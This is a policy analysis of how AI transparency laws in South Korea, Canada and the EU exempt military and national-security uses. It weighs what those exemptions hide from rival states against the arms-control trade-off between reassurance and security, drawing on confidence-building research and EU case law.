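# National-security exemptions in AI transparency laws and what they hide from rival states

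## What AI transparency laws disclose and how they exempt national security

An AI transparency law is a rule that requires a public body or a company to disclose something about the artificial intelligence it builds or uses. Some are statutes, like the European Union's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. Others are standing orders from a government to its own departments, like Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019. Almost all of these laws do not cover the AI that armed forces and intelligence agencies use. Lawyers and campaigners usually treat that gap as a problem for citizens, who cannot hold their own state to account for uses they don't know about. It may also be a problem between states, because the undisclosed uses include the ones that could harm a foreign country.

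### What the laws require, and for whom

Most disclosure duties fall into four kinds. A public register lists AI systems for anyone to read. A use inventory lists the tasks for which each agency uses AI, though governments use the terms "register" and "inventory" loosely. In model documentation, the company that trains a general-purpose model records how it trained and tested the model and what the model can do. Incident reports go to an authority after something goes wrong, typically a death, a serious injury or the failure of critical infrastructure.

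Canada's federal AI register went online in November 2025 with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Each entry gives the system's purpose, its current or intended use, and whether a department built or bought it. The register excludes AI in low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the register's 409 entries, treats them as evidence of how departments present their AI, not as an audit of the systems. Under the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026), the register should also cover each system's data, model training and bias checks. A second version is due by the end of 2026.

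The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's older *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers fewer systems but requires more detail about each. A department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before it puts an automated decision system into service, and must publish the result. The assessment grades the likely effect on people from level I (little or none) to level IV (very high). Above level I, the department must also post a plain-language notice that the decision involves automation. At the higher levels, it must explain the refusal to anyone it denies a benefit.

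Legislators wrote AI transparency laws for domestic readers. Citizens want to know whether a machine contributed to a refusal, customers whether a product is safe to rely on, and regulators whether its maker tested it. AI registers are designed around these needs and collect limited information. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records from 17 registers and repositories that together cover 72 countries, and sorted their contents into 23 kinds of information. The registers shared a core of descriptive fields but rarely included any for risks, legal basis or outside evaluation, and agencies often left existing fields blank. Where two sources covered the same country, their contents overlapped only partly. A foreign analyst who pooled every public source would still have an uneven sample of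 civilian AI.

Many governments do not require even that much. Das and Guha cite a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in which 35 of 36 governments used AI in at least one area. Only three of them required agencies to list their uses, and another ten kept voluntary lists. Much harmless civilian AI therefore goes unlisted without any exemption, so a missing entry is weak evidence of military use.

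### Three forms of exemption

A national-security exemption is any provision that frees military, defence or intelligence uses of AI from a duty to disclose. Drafters write these exemptions in three ways, which affect how much an outsider can still infer.

The broadest exemption is the scope exclusion, which frees an activity from all of a law's duties. Article 4 of South Korea's AI Basic Act excludes defence in this way. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the law firm Cooley (2026) describes it as a comprehensive regime alongside the EU's. The official table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists the limits of the Act's scope under Article 4 and the transparency duty under Article 31. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University,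 includes the Act's list of "high-impact" uses, which range from drinking water and medical devices to hiring, loans and school assessment. The listed uses closest to security are police biometrics and the safe running of nuclear facilities.

The scope of South Korea's exemption depends on whether AI must be both developed and used exclusively for defence or security, or whether either is enough. Summaries of the Act differ on this. The legal publisher Chambers and Partners describes the exempt class as AI "developed and used exclusively" for national defence or security, as designated by Presidential Decree. A summary from the Taiwanese university NYCU has "developed or used solely". *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, mentions only use. On the "and" reading, a model that a company built for the general market and later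 sold to the army would stay under the Act. On the "or" reading, it would be exempt once the army was its only user. The difference matters because general-purpose models are built for the general market. On either reading, an outsider could learn nothing about Korean defence AI, including whether it exists, from the notices and assessments produced under the Act.

The EU AI Act also has a scope exclusion, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) calls the clearest example of the type.

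Canada's Directive exempts national security systems rather than the institutions that use them. Clause 5.4 of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) excluded these systems in a single line. Later versions drop the line, and the exclusion now comes from a parent policy, so a reader of the current Directive alone could miss it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that departments using national security systems for administrative decisions should still follow every requirement they can without injury to national security, and that in some cases they can publish the impact assessment. The ministry of National Defence is subject to the Directive, but the Canadian Armed Forces are not, because the statute that defines a "department" does not cover them.

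An exempt category gives outsiders a little more information, because they can see the ministry's ordinary systems and know that an exempt class exists. But if National Defence publishes nothing about a given task, they can't tell whether it has no AI for that task or has a system in the exempt class. The US federal inventory of AI uses similarly leaves out national security systems.

A redaction right keeps the duty to publish but lets the holder remove sensitive passages. California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models gives companies such a right. Canada's Directive has a similar rule for source code. Departments must release custom code that the government owns, unless the code processes classified data or access-to-information law would protect it. When code is withheld, the public still knows about the system. Redaction reveals the most of the three because an outsider can see that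 a document exists, who is responsible for it and roughly where material is missing.

| Law and provision | Wording of the exemption | Form | What an outsider can still see |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 4 | AI "developed and used exclusively for national defense or security purposes", as designated by decree (summary by Chambers and Partners) | Scope exclusion | That the exclusion exists |
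| EU AI Act | Systems "placed on the market exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes" (summary by Schwab and colleagues) | Scope exclusion | That the exclusion exists |
| Canada, Directive, 2021 text, clause 5.4 | "this Directive does not apply to any National Security Systems" (official text, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat) | Exempt category of system | The ministry's other systems |
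| Canada, Directive, later text, clause 6.2.6 | No release where "the source code is processing data classified as Secret, Top Secret or Protected C" (official text, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat) | Close to a redaction right | The system, without its code |

These clauses account for only part of what goes undisclosed. The Canadian Directive covers only administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, and only systems already in service. Software that identifies vehicles in drone footage makes no such decision, so the Directive would not cover it even without the national-security exemption. Nor would it cover anything still being tested in a military laboratory. Transparency laws deal with how a state treats the people it serves, and much of what an army does falls outside that relationship.

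### How common the exemptions are

The broadest evidence comes from an August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues. They mapped rules on general-purpose AI in the European Union and nineteen countries and territories, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They call all of these AI middle powers, meaning places that influence AI policy but host no developer of the most advanced models. They looked for duties in four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting.

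The researchers counted a jurisdiction as having no rule in an area only after searching its gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites, and after an outside expert had reviewed the result without naming a further instrument. They left out defence and national security entirely. They explain that states often govern military AI through unpublished instruments, and that the absence of such an instrument from the public record "cannot be distinguished from non-existence". Any count would have been incomplete by an amount nobody could estimate.

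This is good evidence that exemptions are common, but weaker evidence that they are universal. Schwab and colleagues write that comparable carve-outs recur across their sample, but they do not count them. The sample also leaves out the United States and China, the two states with most reason to worry about each other's AI. The study covers rules rather than how states use AI, which is what a rival would worry about. Still, an outsider who cannot find out whether a state has rules for its military AI is unlikely to find a list of the systems those rules cover. Abolishing the exemptions would not do much by itself, because even on the civilian side only 22 percent of the provisions in the study are binding law.

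A report by the civil-society network APC (2025) lists the exclusion of defence and national-security systems among the controversial points of South Korea's new Act. MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026) reports that five days after the Act took effect, 33 lawmakers from the ruling party and the largest opposition party submitted a separate bill that would set up a national strategy and a legal framework for defence AI. Such a law could regulate military AI without requiring any public disclosure.

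Oversight bodies may still review exempt uses in secret. In October 2025 Canada's intelligence watchdog, NSIRA, notified ministers of its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025). The agency has a statutory right to full and timely access to information held by the departments under review. Some democracies give their oversight bodies less access. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) examined oversight bodies in six countries, including the UK, the US, Germany and India, and found that at most one could lawfully receive notice within 72 hours that its own state had authorised an autonomous cyber weapon. The statutes that give these bodies access to classified files often also bar them from particular ongoing operations. The scoring is the researchers' own and covers only cyber weapons, but it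 suggests that even legislators with security clearance may not see the uses that would most alarm a foreign government. The paper also notes that no state has publicly disclosed a legal review of an AI-driven cyber tool, although a protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to review new weapons.

### What a rival state would look for

Foreign governments read these disclosures for a different purpose than citizens do, and three terms help describe it. The first is end use, which is the task someone puts an AI system to, as distinct from what the system can do. One language model can summarise benefit claims in one ministry and intercepted messages in another, with identical documentation in both. Lawmakers seem to agree that the task matters. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions target what an actor does with a system nearly four times as often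 as what the system can do.

Reassurance means convincing a rival that one is not preparing to attack or to take a dangerous risk. A state might try to show, for example, that none of its AI systems can order a missile launch. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a notification or an exchange of data, that reduces the risk of states misreading each other. The classic example is advance notice of a large military exercise. Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, draws on a United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research project on such measures for AI, which identified miscalculation, escalation and proliferation as the main dangers of AI for global security. Arda also counts the military exclusion among the gaps in the EU AI Act.

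These observations suggest that domestic transparency laws leave out the AI uses most relevant to reassuring rival states. Anyone can check what the laws leave out by reading the exemptions, but it is much less certain that these uses are what worry rivals most. A rival might care more about how capable a model is, or how many chips a country owns, than about any list of military tasks. It might also learn about the missing uses from satellites, spies or published contracts. Or the details that would reassure it might also help it attack, which would give the exemptions a sound reason even if they do omit the most relevant uses.

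## Which uses of AI rivals most need to see, and why states hide them

Two states can fear each other even when neither wants a war. Jervis (1978) gave the classic explanation in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. No higher authority protects states, so each one arms itself, and the steps that make one state safer often make others less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet of that size could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. British ministers saw Germany's new navy as a weapon against them and often overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germany.

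The dilemma weakens when outsiders can easily tell a threatening use of a technology from a harmless one. Jervis applied this property, called distinguishability, to attack and defence. A state that relies on border forts can protect itself but can't use them to invade anyone, and its neighbours can see that. Peaceful states can then recognise each other, and they get some warning when one of them starts buying the weapons needed to attack. Jervis thought that a clear difference between offensive and defensive forces "comes close to abolishing" the dilemma.

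In practice, it is often unclear whether a weapon is offensive or defensive. Delegates at the disarmament talks between the world wars spent much of their time arguing over which weapons were offensive. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought the answer depended on whether you were holding the weapon or facing it. In 1973 Egypt used air defences, which seem purely defensive, to cover its attack on Israel. A state whose forces are peaceful today may also have more aggressive leaders later.

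### Why end use tells a rival more than capability

It is hard even to tell military AI from civilian AI. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) judge how distinguishable a technology's military and civilian versions are by its physical features, how states develop it, how they deploy it, and how long it takes to convert a civilian version to military use. Warships are easy to tell from merchant ships because they carry heavy guns and armour and shipyards build them differently. Military and civilian AI are hard to distinguish on all four criteria. A model has no visible shape, developers train military and civilian versions in much the same way, and an army can give a commercial model a new task without rebuilding it.

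*New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) argues that because one general-purpose model can serve many tasks, possession of the technology "cannot predict how a party intends to use it". A rival can learn from a test score what a state could attempt, but it learns more about what the state is preparing to do from how the model is used. A rival has little to fear from a model that schedules an army's truck repairs, but if the same model proposes targets for missiles, the rival will want to know who approves those targets.

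Capability still matters, because end use can change quickly. A shipyard needs years to build a new fleet, but an army can move software from the repair depot to the targeting cell much faster. A disclosure about end use therefore goes out of date sooner than a count of ships, and a cautious rival will also ask what the state's best models could do if their tasks changed. But the public record already contains some information about capability and very little about military end use. This gap is the basis for the central claim that transparency laws leave out the uses most relevant to reassuring rivals.

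### Four uses that worry rivals

Some military uses of AI are more alarming than others. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan 2025), a study for a Canadian think tank, separates uses that affect the decision to use force from back-office tasks such as recruitment, where the main concerns are fairness and privacy. Four uses come up repeatedly in the expert literature.

**Nuclear command and warning.** The worst fear is a launch that no human decided on, which Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre discuss in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated system, Perimeter, to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Leaders who trust such a "dead hand" have less reason to launch early on an uncertain warning, so a rival can't dismiss the idea as too reckless for anyone to try.

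AI could also cause a war through a false warning. Machine-learning systems need many examples to learn from, and no country has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack. People also tend to accept a machine's output. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that an alarm about an American attack was false, and he was right. A rival would want to know whether an officer in his position could still overrule the system.

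**Autonomous target selection.** Some weapons can pick and attack a target without a further human decision. If one fires on a patrol boat in disputed waters, the victim can't tell whether the other government ordered the attack or the software made a mistake. The CNAS report contrasts such weapons with soldiers, who can follow an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Its judgement that no AI system could understand such broad guidance is now out of date, but a rival still doesn't know what instructions a particular drone has or how the drone will interpret them. A drone that has lost its radio link may also keep fighting after both governments have agreed to a ceasefire.

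**Decision-support software for commanders** ranks targets, forecasts enemy moves or recommends actions, and a human formally decides. Rivals may doubt how much that human contributes. Marijan (2025), in *Trust by Design?*, cites press reports that some Israeli operators in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target, often only to confirm that the target was male. Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so outsiders cannot tell how typical this was. Israel has said that it does not use AI to select targets without human involvement, but Marijan noted in her earlier study that this has not satisfied people alarmed by the reports. In a crisis between nuclear powers, a rival would worry that the other side's commanders were approving recommendations faster than anyone could check them.

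**Offensive cyber operations.** An AI system that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them. A rival may fear that the attacker is already inside its power grid or military networks, waiting for a war. The literature is less helpful on this use than on the other three. Horowitz and Scharre observed in the CNAS report that researchers had done relatively little work on how AI and cybersecurity interact.

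The list reflects the views of experts, mostly in North America, and rival governments rarely publish what they fear. It is also incomplete, since a government could worry just as much about AI that tracks its submarines or mobile missiles. Still, all four uses fall within the military and intelligence activities that transparency laws normally exempt.

### Proposed measures, and what states think of them

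Horowitz and Scharre examined confidence-building measures for several of these uses as ideas for discussion, not recommendations. Nuclear powers could agree that a human will make every launch decision. They could also agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines or aircraft that return to base. As of 2021, Horowitz and Scharre knew of no state that had deployed such a craft, although Russia was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed undersea drone.

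For autonomous weapons, the CNAS report proposes an agreement like the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their navies. Under the new agreement, states could give notice before sending autonomous craft into a disputed area and set up a hotline for accidents. They could also declare some areas off limits, or mark their drones with lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. The markings are the weakest of these ideas, because a state can put any marking it likes on a drone. Rules of behaviour are stronger, since other navies can watch what a drone does even though they can't read its code.

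The best evidence of what governments themselves think comes from a closed workshop that the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held in late May 2024 with delegates from all the UN's regional groups. Puscas describes it in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. The delegates scored ten measures, some in two versions, from 1 (none) to 4 (high). They gave one score for acceptability, meaning political acceptance and feasibility, and one for impact, meaning the good they expected the measure to do.

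| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Military-to-military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree principles or limits for specific high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how the state conducts legal reviews of AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
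| New UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The use-specific measure had the highest impact score in the survey, and its acceptability score fell furthest below its impact score. National strategies were the most acceptable measure, but delegates expected less from them. The high expectations for a measure about particular uses support the central claim, but only to a limited extent. The differences are a few tenths of a point, and Puscas calls the results illustrative of the states that took part. The use-specific measure also calls for agreed limits, which states could accept without disclosing any of their systems. Delegates rated private talks between militaries almost as highly for impact and found them easier to accept, so some of the most useful reassurance may never appear in a public register.

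### How much a disclosure can change a rival's mind

A disclosure reassures a rival only if a dangerous state would be less likely to make it. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has automated part of its decision to launch nuclear weapons. Imagine 100 states that look the same from outside, where 30 have automated part of the decision and 70 (the "restrained" states) have not. For each piece of evidence, the table shows how many states in each group would produce it, and the rival's new estimate of the chance of automation after seeing it.

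| What the rival sees | Automated states (of 30) | Restrained states (of 70) | New chance of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of civilian AI uses | 15 | 35 | 15 of 50, or 30% |
| A disclosure three times likelier from a restrained state | 6 | 42 | 6 of 48, or 12.5% |
| A general promise of human control | 27 | 63 | 27 of 90, or 30% |
| A refusal to make the disclosure in the second row | 24 | 28 | 24 of 52, or 46% |

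Half of the automated states and half of the restrained ones publish a civilian list, so the list leaves the estimate at 30%, however long and accurate it is. The general promise doesn't change the estimate either, because 90% of each group would make it. The disclosure in the second row cuts the estimate by more than half, because only 20% of the automated states would make it, compared with 60% of the restrained ones.

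The last row helps explain why governments value exemptions. When others expect a disclosure, refusing to make it looks suspicious. A national-security exemption makes silence normal, so a rival learns nothing from it. This protects restrained states from false suspicion, but it also covers for states with something to hide.

A disclosure belongs in the second row if it would be hard for a dangerous state to fake. A government might let foreign officers watch a launch drill, or publish a rule that its own parliament could check. Horowitz and Scharre presume in the CNAS report that most states would sign an agreement on human control of launches only if it matched what they already did. If so, rivals could learn something about a state's practice from its signature. But Horowitz and Scharre also accept that some states might sign and then cheat, and the more likely a rival thinks this is,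 the less the signature differs from a general promise. The same test applies to public statements on human control, such as those from the United States and China.

### The transparency-security trade-off

States have a serious reason to avoid the disclosures that would reassure rivals most, because information detailed enough to convince a rival may also help it attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency-security trade-off and regard it as the main obstacle to arms control.

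Their model has two states, one that might arm in secret and one that monitors it. In each period, a secret weapons programme succeeds with probability λ, and if it does, the other state learns of the new weapon. If the programme is still unfinished, monitoring detects it with probability τ. The chance that cheating is exposed in each period is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ). If λ is 0.1, an invented figure, raising τ from 0.2 to 0.7 raises that chance from 28% to 73%. A deal deters cheating when the chance of exposure times the cheater's loss from the deal collapsing is at least as large as the gain from cheating.

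Inspections make cheating easier to detect, so they should make deals easier to reach. But inspectors also learn where a base is weak or how many troops guard it, which improves the monitoring state's prospects in a war. If they learn enough, that state does better by breaking the deal and using the information. In some cases, an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, so there is no deal that both sides would keep.

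Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three historical cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections, although it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have shown its military weaknesses, while France refused to rely on limits that it could not inspect. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. The Iraqi case is a reason for caution about the central claim, because it shows that a state may hide things from a rival even when the truth would reassure that rival.

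The trade-off may be especially harsh for AI. Besides distinguishability, Vaynman and Volpe consider integration, meaning how widely armies and the civilian economy use a technology. Inspecting a widely used technology exposes much else. They classified 24 weapons technologies by these two properties and found that states had reached almost no agreements on those that were both hard to distinguish and widely integrated, which they call the "dead zone".

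Anti-satellite weapons are their main example. The United States sought a verifiable ban in 1978, but many ordinary spacecraft could also disable a satellite. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle in the ban, though the Americans considered it civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions could create "an unacceptable risk" of disclosing information.

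Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the same zone. They expect the signs of its end use to lie in a system's code, and AI to be built into so many other military and commercial systems that showing one may expose several. AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied, so this is a forecast. They also studied agreements to limit weapons, which require good evidence that nobody is cheating. Reassurance can begin with weaker evidence, because a disclosure that proves nothing is still useful if it lowers a rival's estimate from 30% to 12.5%.

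### Disclosing the rules without the details

Supporters of more openness reply that a state can disclose its rules, its procedures and the kinds of task it gives to AI while keeping its performance data secret. It could say that two officers must approve any launch without revealing a missile's range. It could also say that it uses AI to rank targets but withhold the error rate.

The United States already promotes strict legal reviews of new weapons without sharing the reviews themselves, and the CNAS report suggests that militaries likewise describe how they test AI without sharing the tests. In 2015 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute proposed that states exchange information about their procedures for deploying weapons and the degree of human control in each system, and Marijan revives the idea. Shoker and colleagues would go further and have states share the results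 of safety tests, which show how a model behaves while revealing less about how its makers built it. Shoker headed a team at OpenAI, and the proposal would give AI companies a part in diplomacy.

The reply is persuasive against the broadest exemptions. A scope exclusion lets a ministry withhold both its rules and its code, although the argument for secrecy is much stronger for the code. A redaction right could in principle let the ministry withhold the code while still requiring it to publish the rules.

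Publishing a rule fails, first, where nobody can check it. An outsider can't tell from a drone's shape whether its software waits for human approval, so a published rule may be no better than the general promise in the worked example. Checking the rule would require access to the system, which brings back the trade-off. Managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits, might reduce this problem but not solve it.

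States can also have reason to keep their rules for using AI secret. If a navy announces that its drones never fire first, an enemy knows it can safely take the first shot. If a state publishes how long its commanders take to approve a strike, an enemy learns how fast to move. Even a promise of human control over nuclear launches is risky for a state that fears a strike on its leaders, because it suggests that killing them might prevent retaliation. Coe and Vaynman observe that voluntary reports may let a rival infer things the state did not mean to disclose. A list of permitted tasks with one obvious gap would allow such an inference.

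Sharing procedures may also help a rival fight better. Horowitz and Scharre point out in the CNAS report that a state which learns good testing methods from its competitor will have fewer accidents but also field more reliable weapons. Governments seem reluctant to share even an outline of their procedures. In the UNIDIR survey, publishing the method of legal reviews scored 3.0 for acceptability, against 3.3 for paying to train other countries' reviewers. Puscas suggests that states may be less willing to share information about their own processes.

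Voluntary reporting has a poor record in biological arms control. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, are supposed to file yearly forms about their research. Many don't, and some forms contain errors because national agencies failed to coordinate. These mistakes can look like deceit and leave a rival more suspicious than if the state had filed nothing.

How well the reply works therefore depends on the use. For nuclear launch decisions, a state can give the reassuring fact in one sentence, and most states would lose little by publishing it, though a rival would still want some way to check it. For autonomous craft at sea, states can agree on visible behaviour and keep the software secret. Vaynman and Volpe favour this approach for technologies in the dead zone, but admit that a state learns of a violation only after the damage is done. Decision support is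 harder because what matters is how carefully tired officers read a screen, which no published procedure can establish.

States have the least room to be open about cyber operations. A state could publish a rule against breaking into nuclear command networks, but its rivals could not check whether it complied, because successful intrusions leave little trace. To prove restraint, the state would have to reveal which networks it has entered and which software flaws it knows about, and its targets would then fix those flaws.

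## The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much like older EU laws on machinery and toys, it requires companies to test a risky product, document how it works and accept supervision before selling it. Most duties fall on providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have fewer. The Act bans a few practices outright and classes a longer list of uses as "high-risk", including AI for hiring, policing and border control. Article 2(3) exempts software that picks targets for air strikes, although such software could do more damage than almost anything on that list.

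### The wording of Article 2(3)

The article first leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, whichever body a state entrusts with the work. Its main exclusion then covers AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The quotations are from the text reproduced by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

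Those two phrases seem to conflict. "Exclusively" suggests that a single civilian use brings a system under the Act, while "where and in so far" suggests that each use counts separately. *Recital 24* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) reconciles them. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. A company that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes must make it comply with the Act, because the system is not exclusively military. The army that buys it still has no duties under the Act when using it for military purposes, because each use counts separately. Military use of a product that the maker sold only to civilians is exempt for the same reason.

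The EU AI Act exempts AI systems that are marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military purposes. Because "or" joins these conditions, exclusively military use is enough for the exemption, even if the maker designed the product for hospitals. Summaries of South Korea's law leave open whether the same is true there.

The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so a private contractor that sorts intercepted messages for an intelligence agency is as exempt as the agency. But because the exclusion depends on the purpose of the AI's use, a defence ministry is not automatically exempt. If it uses AI to screen applicants for civilian accounting jobs, it would struggle to call that an exclusively military purpose and would probably have the same duties as any other employer.

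The last part of the exclusion covers foreign systems, according to *Article 2*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The Act normally applies to companies abroad if people in the EU use what their systems produce. Suppose an American firm analyses satellite images on servers in Virginia and sends a European army reports on tank movements. The firm never markets its system in the EU, and the army uses the reports only for defence, so the Act does not apply. Without this rule, allies might have had to complete EU paperwork for their intelligence software.

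### The reasons for leaving defence out

EU lawmakers gave two main justifications for the exemption in Recital 24. The first is constitutional, because national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. The second, which applies only to military and defence uses, is that public international law already governs them and is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. For national security, lawmakers also cited the agencies' operational needs and the national rules that already bind them.

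The constitutional reason for the exemption is consistent with the Act's purpose. The first recital gives that purpose as improving the internal market, the area of free trade among member states, and a trade law is poorly suited to supervising armies. Even if the EU institutions wanted a European register of military AI, they could not easily create one, because the information belongs to 27 national governments.

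The appeal to international law is weaker. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, list the treaties that would apply, among them the Hague Regulations of 1907 and the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. They doubt that these treaties restrain anyone in time, since tribunals act years after a war crime, if at all. A further problem for a rival state is that the laws of war restrict what an army does with its weapons but do not require it to disclose which software it uses. They have no equivalent of the Act's technical files and public database.

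National rules can be stricter than critics suggest. Constantino and van der Linden describe a 2017 Dutch law that requires the country's intelligence service to use accurate data and trustworthy models. They think this law may match some of the Act's requirements. But other countries have different rules, and some have intelligence services with a questionable record. The meaning of national security also varies across the EU.

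Recital 24 brings a military system under the Act if someone uses it "temporarily or permanently" for civilian, humanitarian or police work. The new user must then make the system comply. An army that lends its drone-image software to a rescue service after a flood could trigger this rule.

Several experts interviewed for *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) think the check comes too late. By then, regulators cannot fully reconstruct how the developer collected data or trained the model, and some of the data may be classified. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that procurement and certification standards already bind military systems in practice. Either way, a rival state would learn little from the new paperwork, which would describe the rescue service's use of the software but not the army's.

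### How the exclusion grew

The European Commission proposed a narrower exclusion in 2021. It covered only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" and did not mention national security. The accompanying recital limited it to uses that fall under the EU's common foreign and security policy.

Member states' governments widened the exemption during negotiations in the Council. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2021, added national security to the text and the argument about international law to the recital. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper that seven other organisations signed or endorsed, opposed the change. The groups argued that the Act sets basic standards for accuracy and security and does not regulate security policy, and that nobody can say in advance that a product will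 serve only national security. They gave the example of Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. It is nominally a national-security tool, but police forces allegedly also used and abused it.

The groups proposed limiting the military exclusion to operations by military forces under the common foreign and security policy, and keeping EU law in force for national-security uses wherever it otherwise applied. The second change mattered most to them because they were mainly concerned about the surveillance of people in Europe. They still accepted some exclusion for military operations.

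The Council's formal position of December 2022 dropped the word "exclusively" from the exclusion and applied it to any type of entity. Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the Commission's wording, which excluded only military systems. They reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online. The final text keeps the Council's national-security exclusion and its application to any type of entity, but restores "exclusively". Parliament and the civil-society groups had mostly lost. Even if they had won on national security, the Act would still not have covered an army's targeting software, so a foreign military would have gained very little.

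### The objection from EU case law

The strongest legal argument against the exclusion rests on a 2020 judgment of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, and others had challenged national laws that required telecommunications companies to keep customers' data for security purposes. The court ruled that a national-security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. EU law still applies when a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers, though not when the government acts on its own.

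The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that Article 2(3) may contradict this ruling because it exempts private firms as well as governments. She adds that the Court's case law ranks above the Act, so a future judgment could narrow the exclusion. Constantino and van der Linden conclude more modestly from the same case that the treaty did not require lawmakers to exempt these uses.

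Member states responded to the ruling in 2021 by writing an exclusion that covered both public and private actors into their draft of another law, on the privacy of electronic communications. Vogiatzoglou calls the clause in the AI Act almost a verbatim copy of that exclusion. The clause's legal basis is the treaty article that reserves national security to the states.

The modest version of the objection is easier to defend. The 2020 case concerned privacy rules that already applied to telecommunications companies, and lawmakers arguably have more freedom to decide how far a new law extends. Those companies were also acting under orders, whereas a firm chooses to sell software to an army under a contract. The Court might not find either difference decisive.

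It also defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state from serious threats, such as terrorism, that are present or foreseeable. A general and permanent risk of crime or unrest is a matter of public security. This distinction would be hard to apply to AI products because, as Vogiatzoglou points out, a company putting a product on the market cannot know which kind of threat it will be used against.

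Data-protection law also limits the exclusion, because EU privacy rules may still apply when an intelligence agency analyses personal data that a private company collected. This helps people in Europe more than foreign governments. Software that tracks missiles or submarines uses no personal data, so the rules do not cover some of the systems that would worry a rival most. Even if the Court struck down the exemption for contractors, their files would go mainly to European regulators, and work done entirely by a government would stay exempt.

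### What applies now

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), published on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, made this change and amended other paragraphs of Article 2, but it left the military exclusion as it was.

| Duties | Date they apply |
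|---|---|
| Bans on prohibited practices | 2 February 2025, with two more from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

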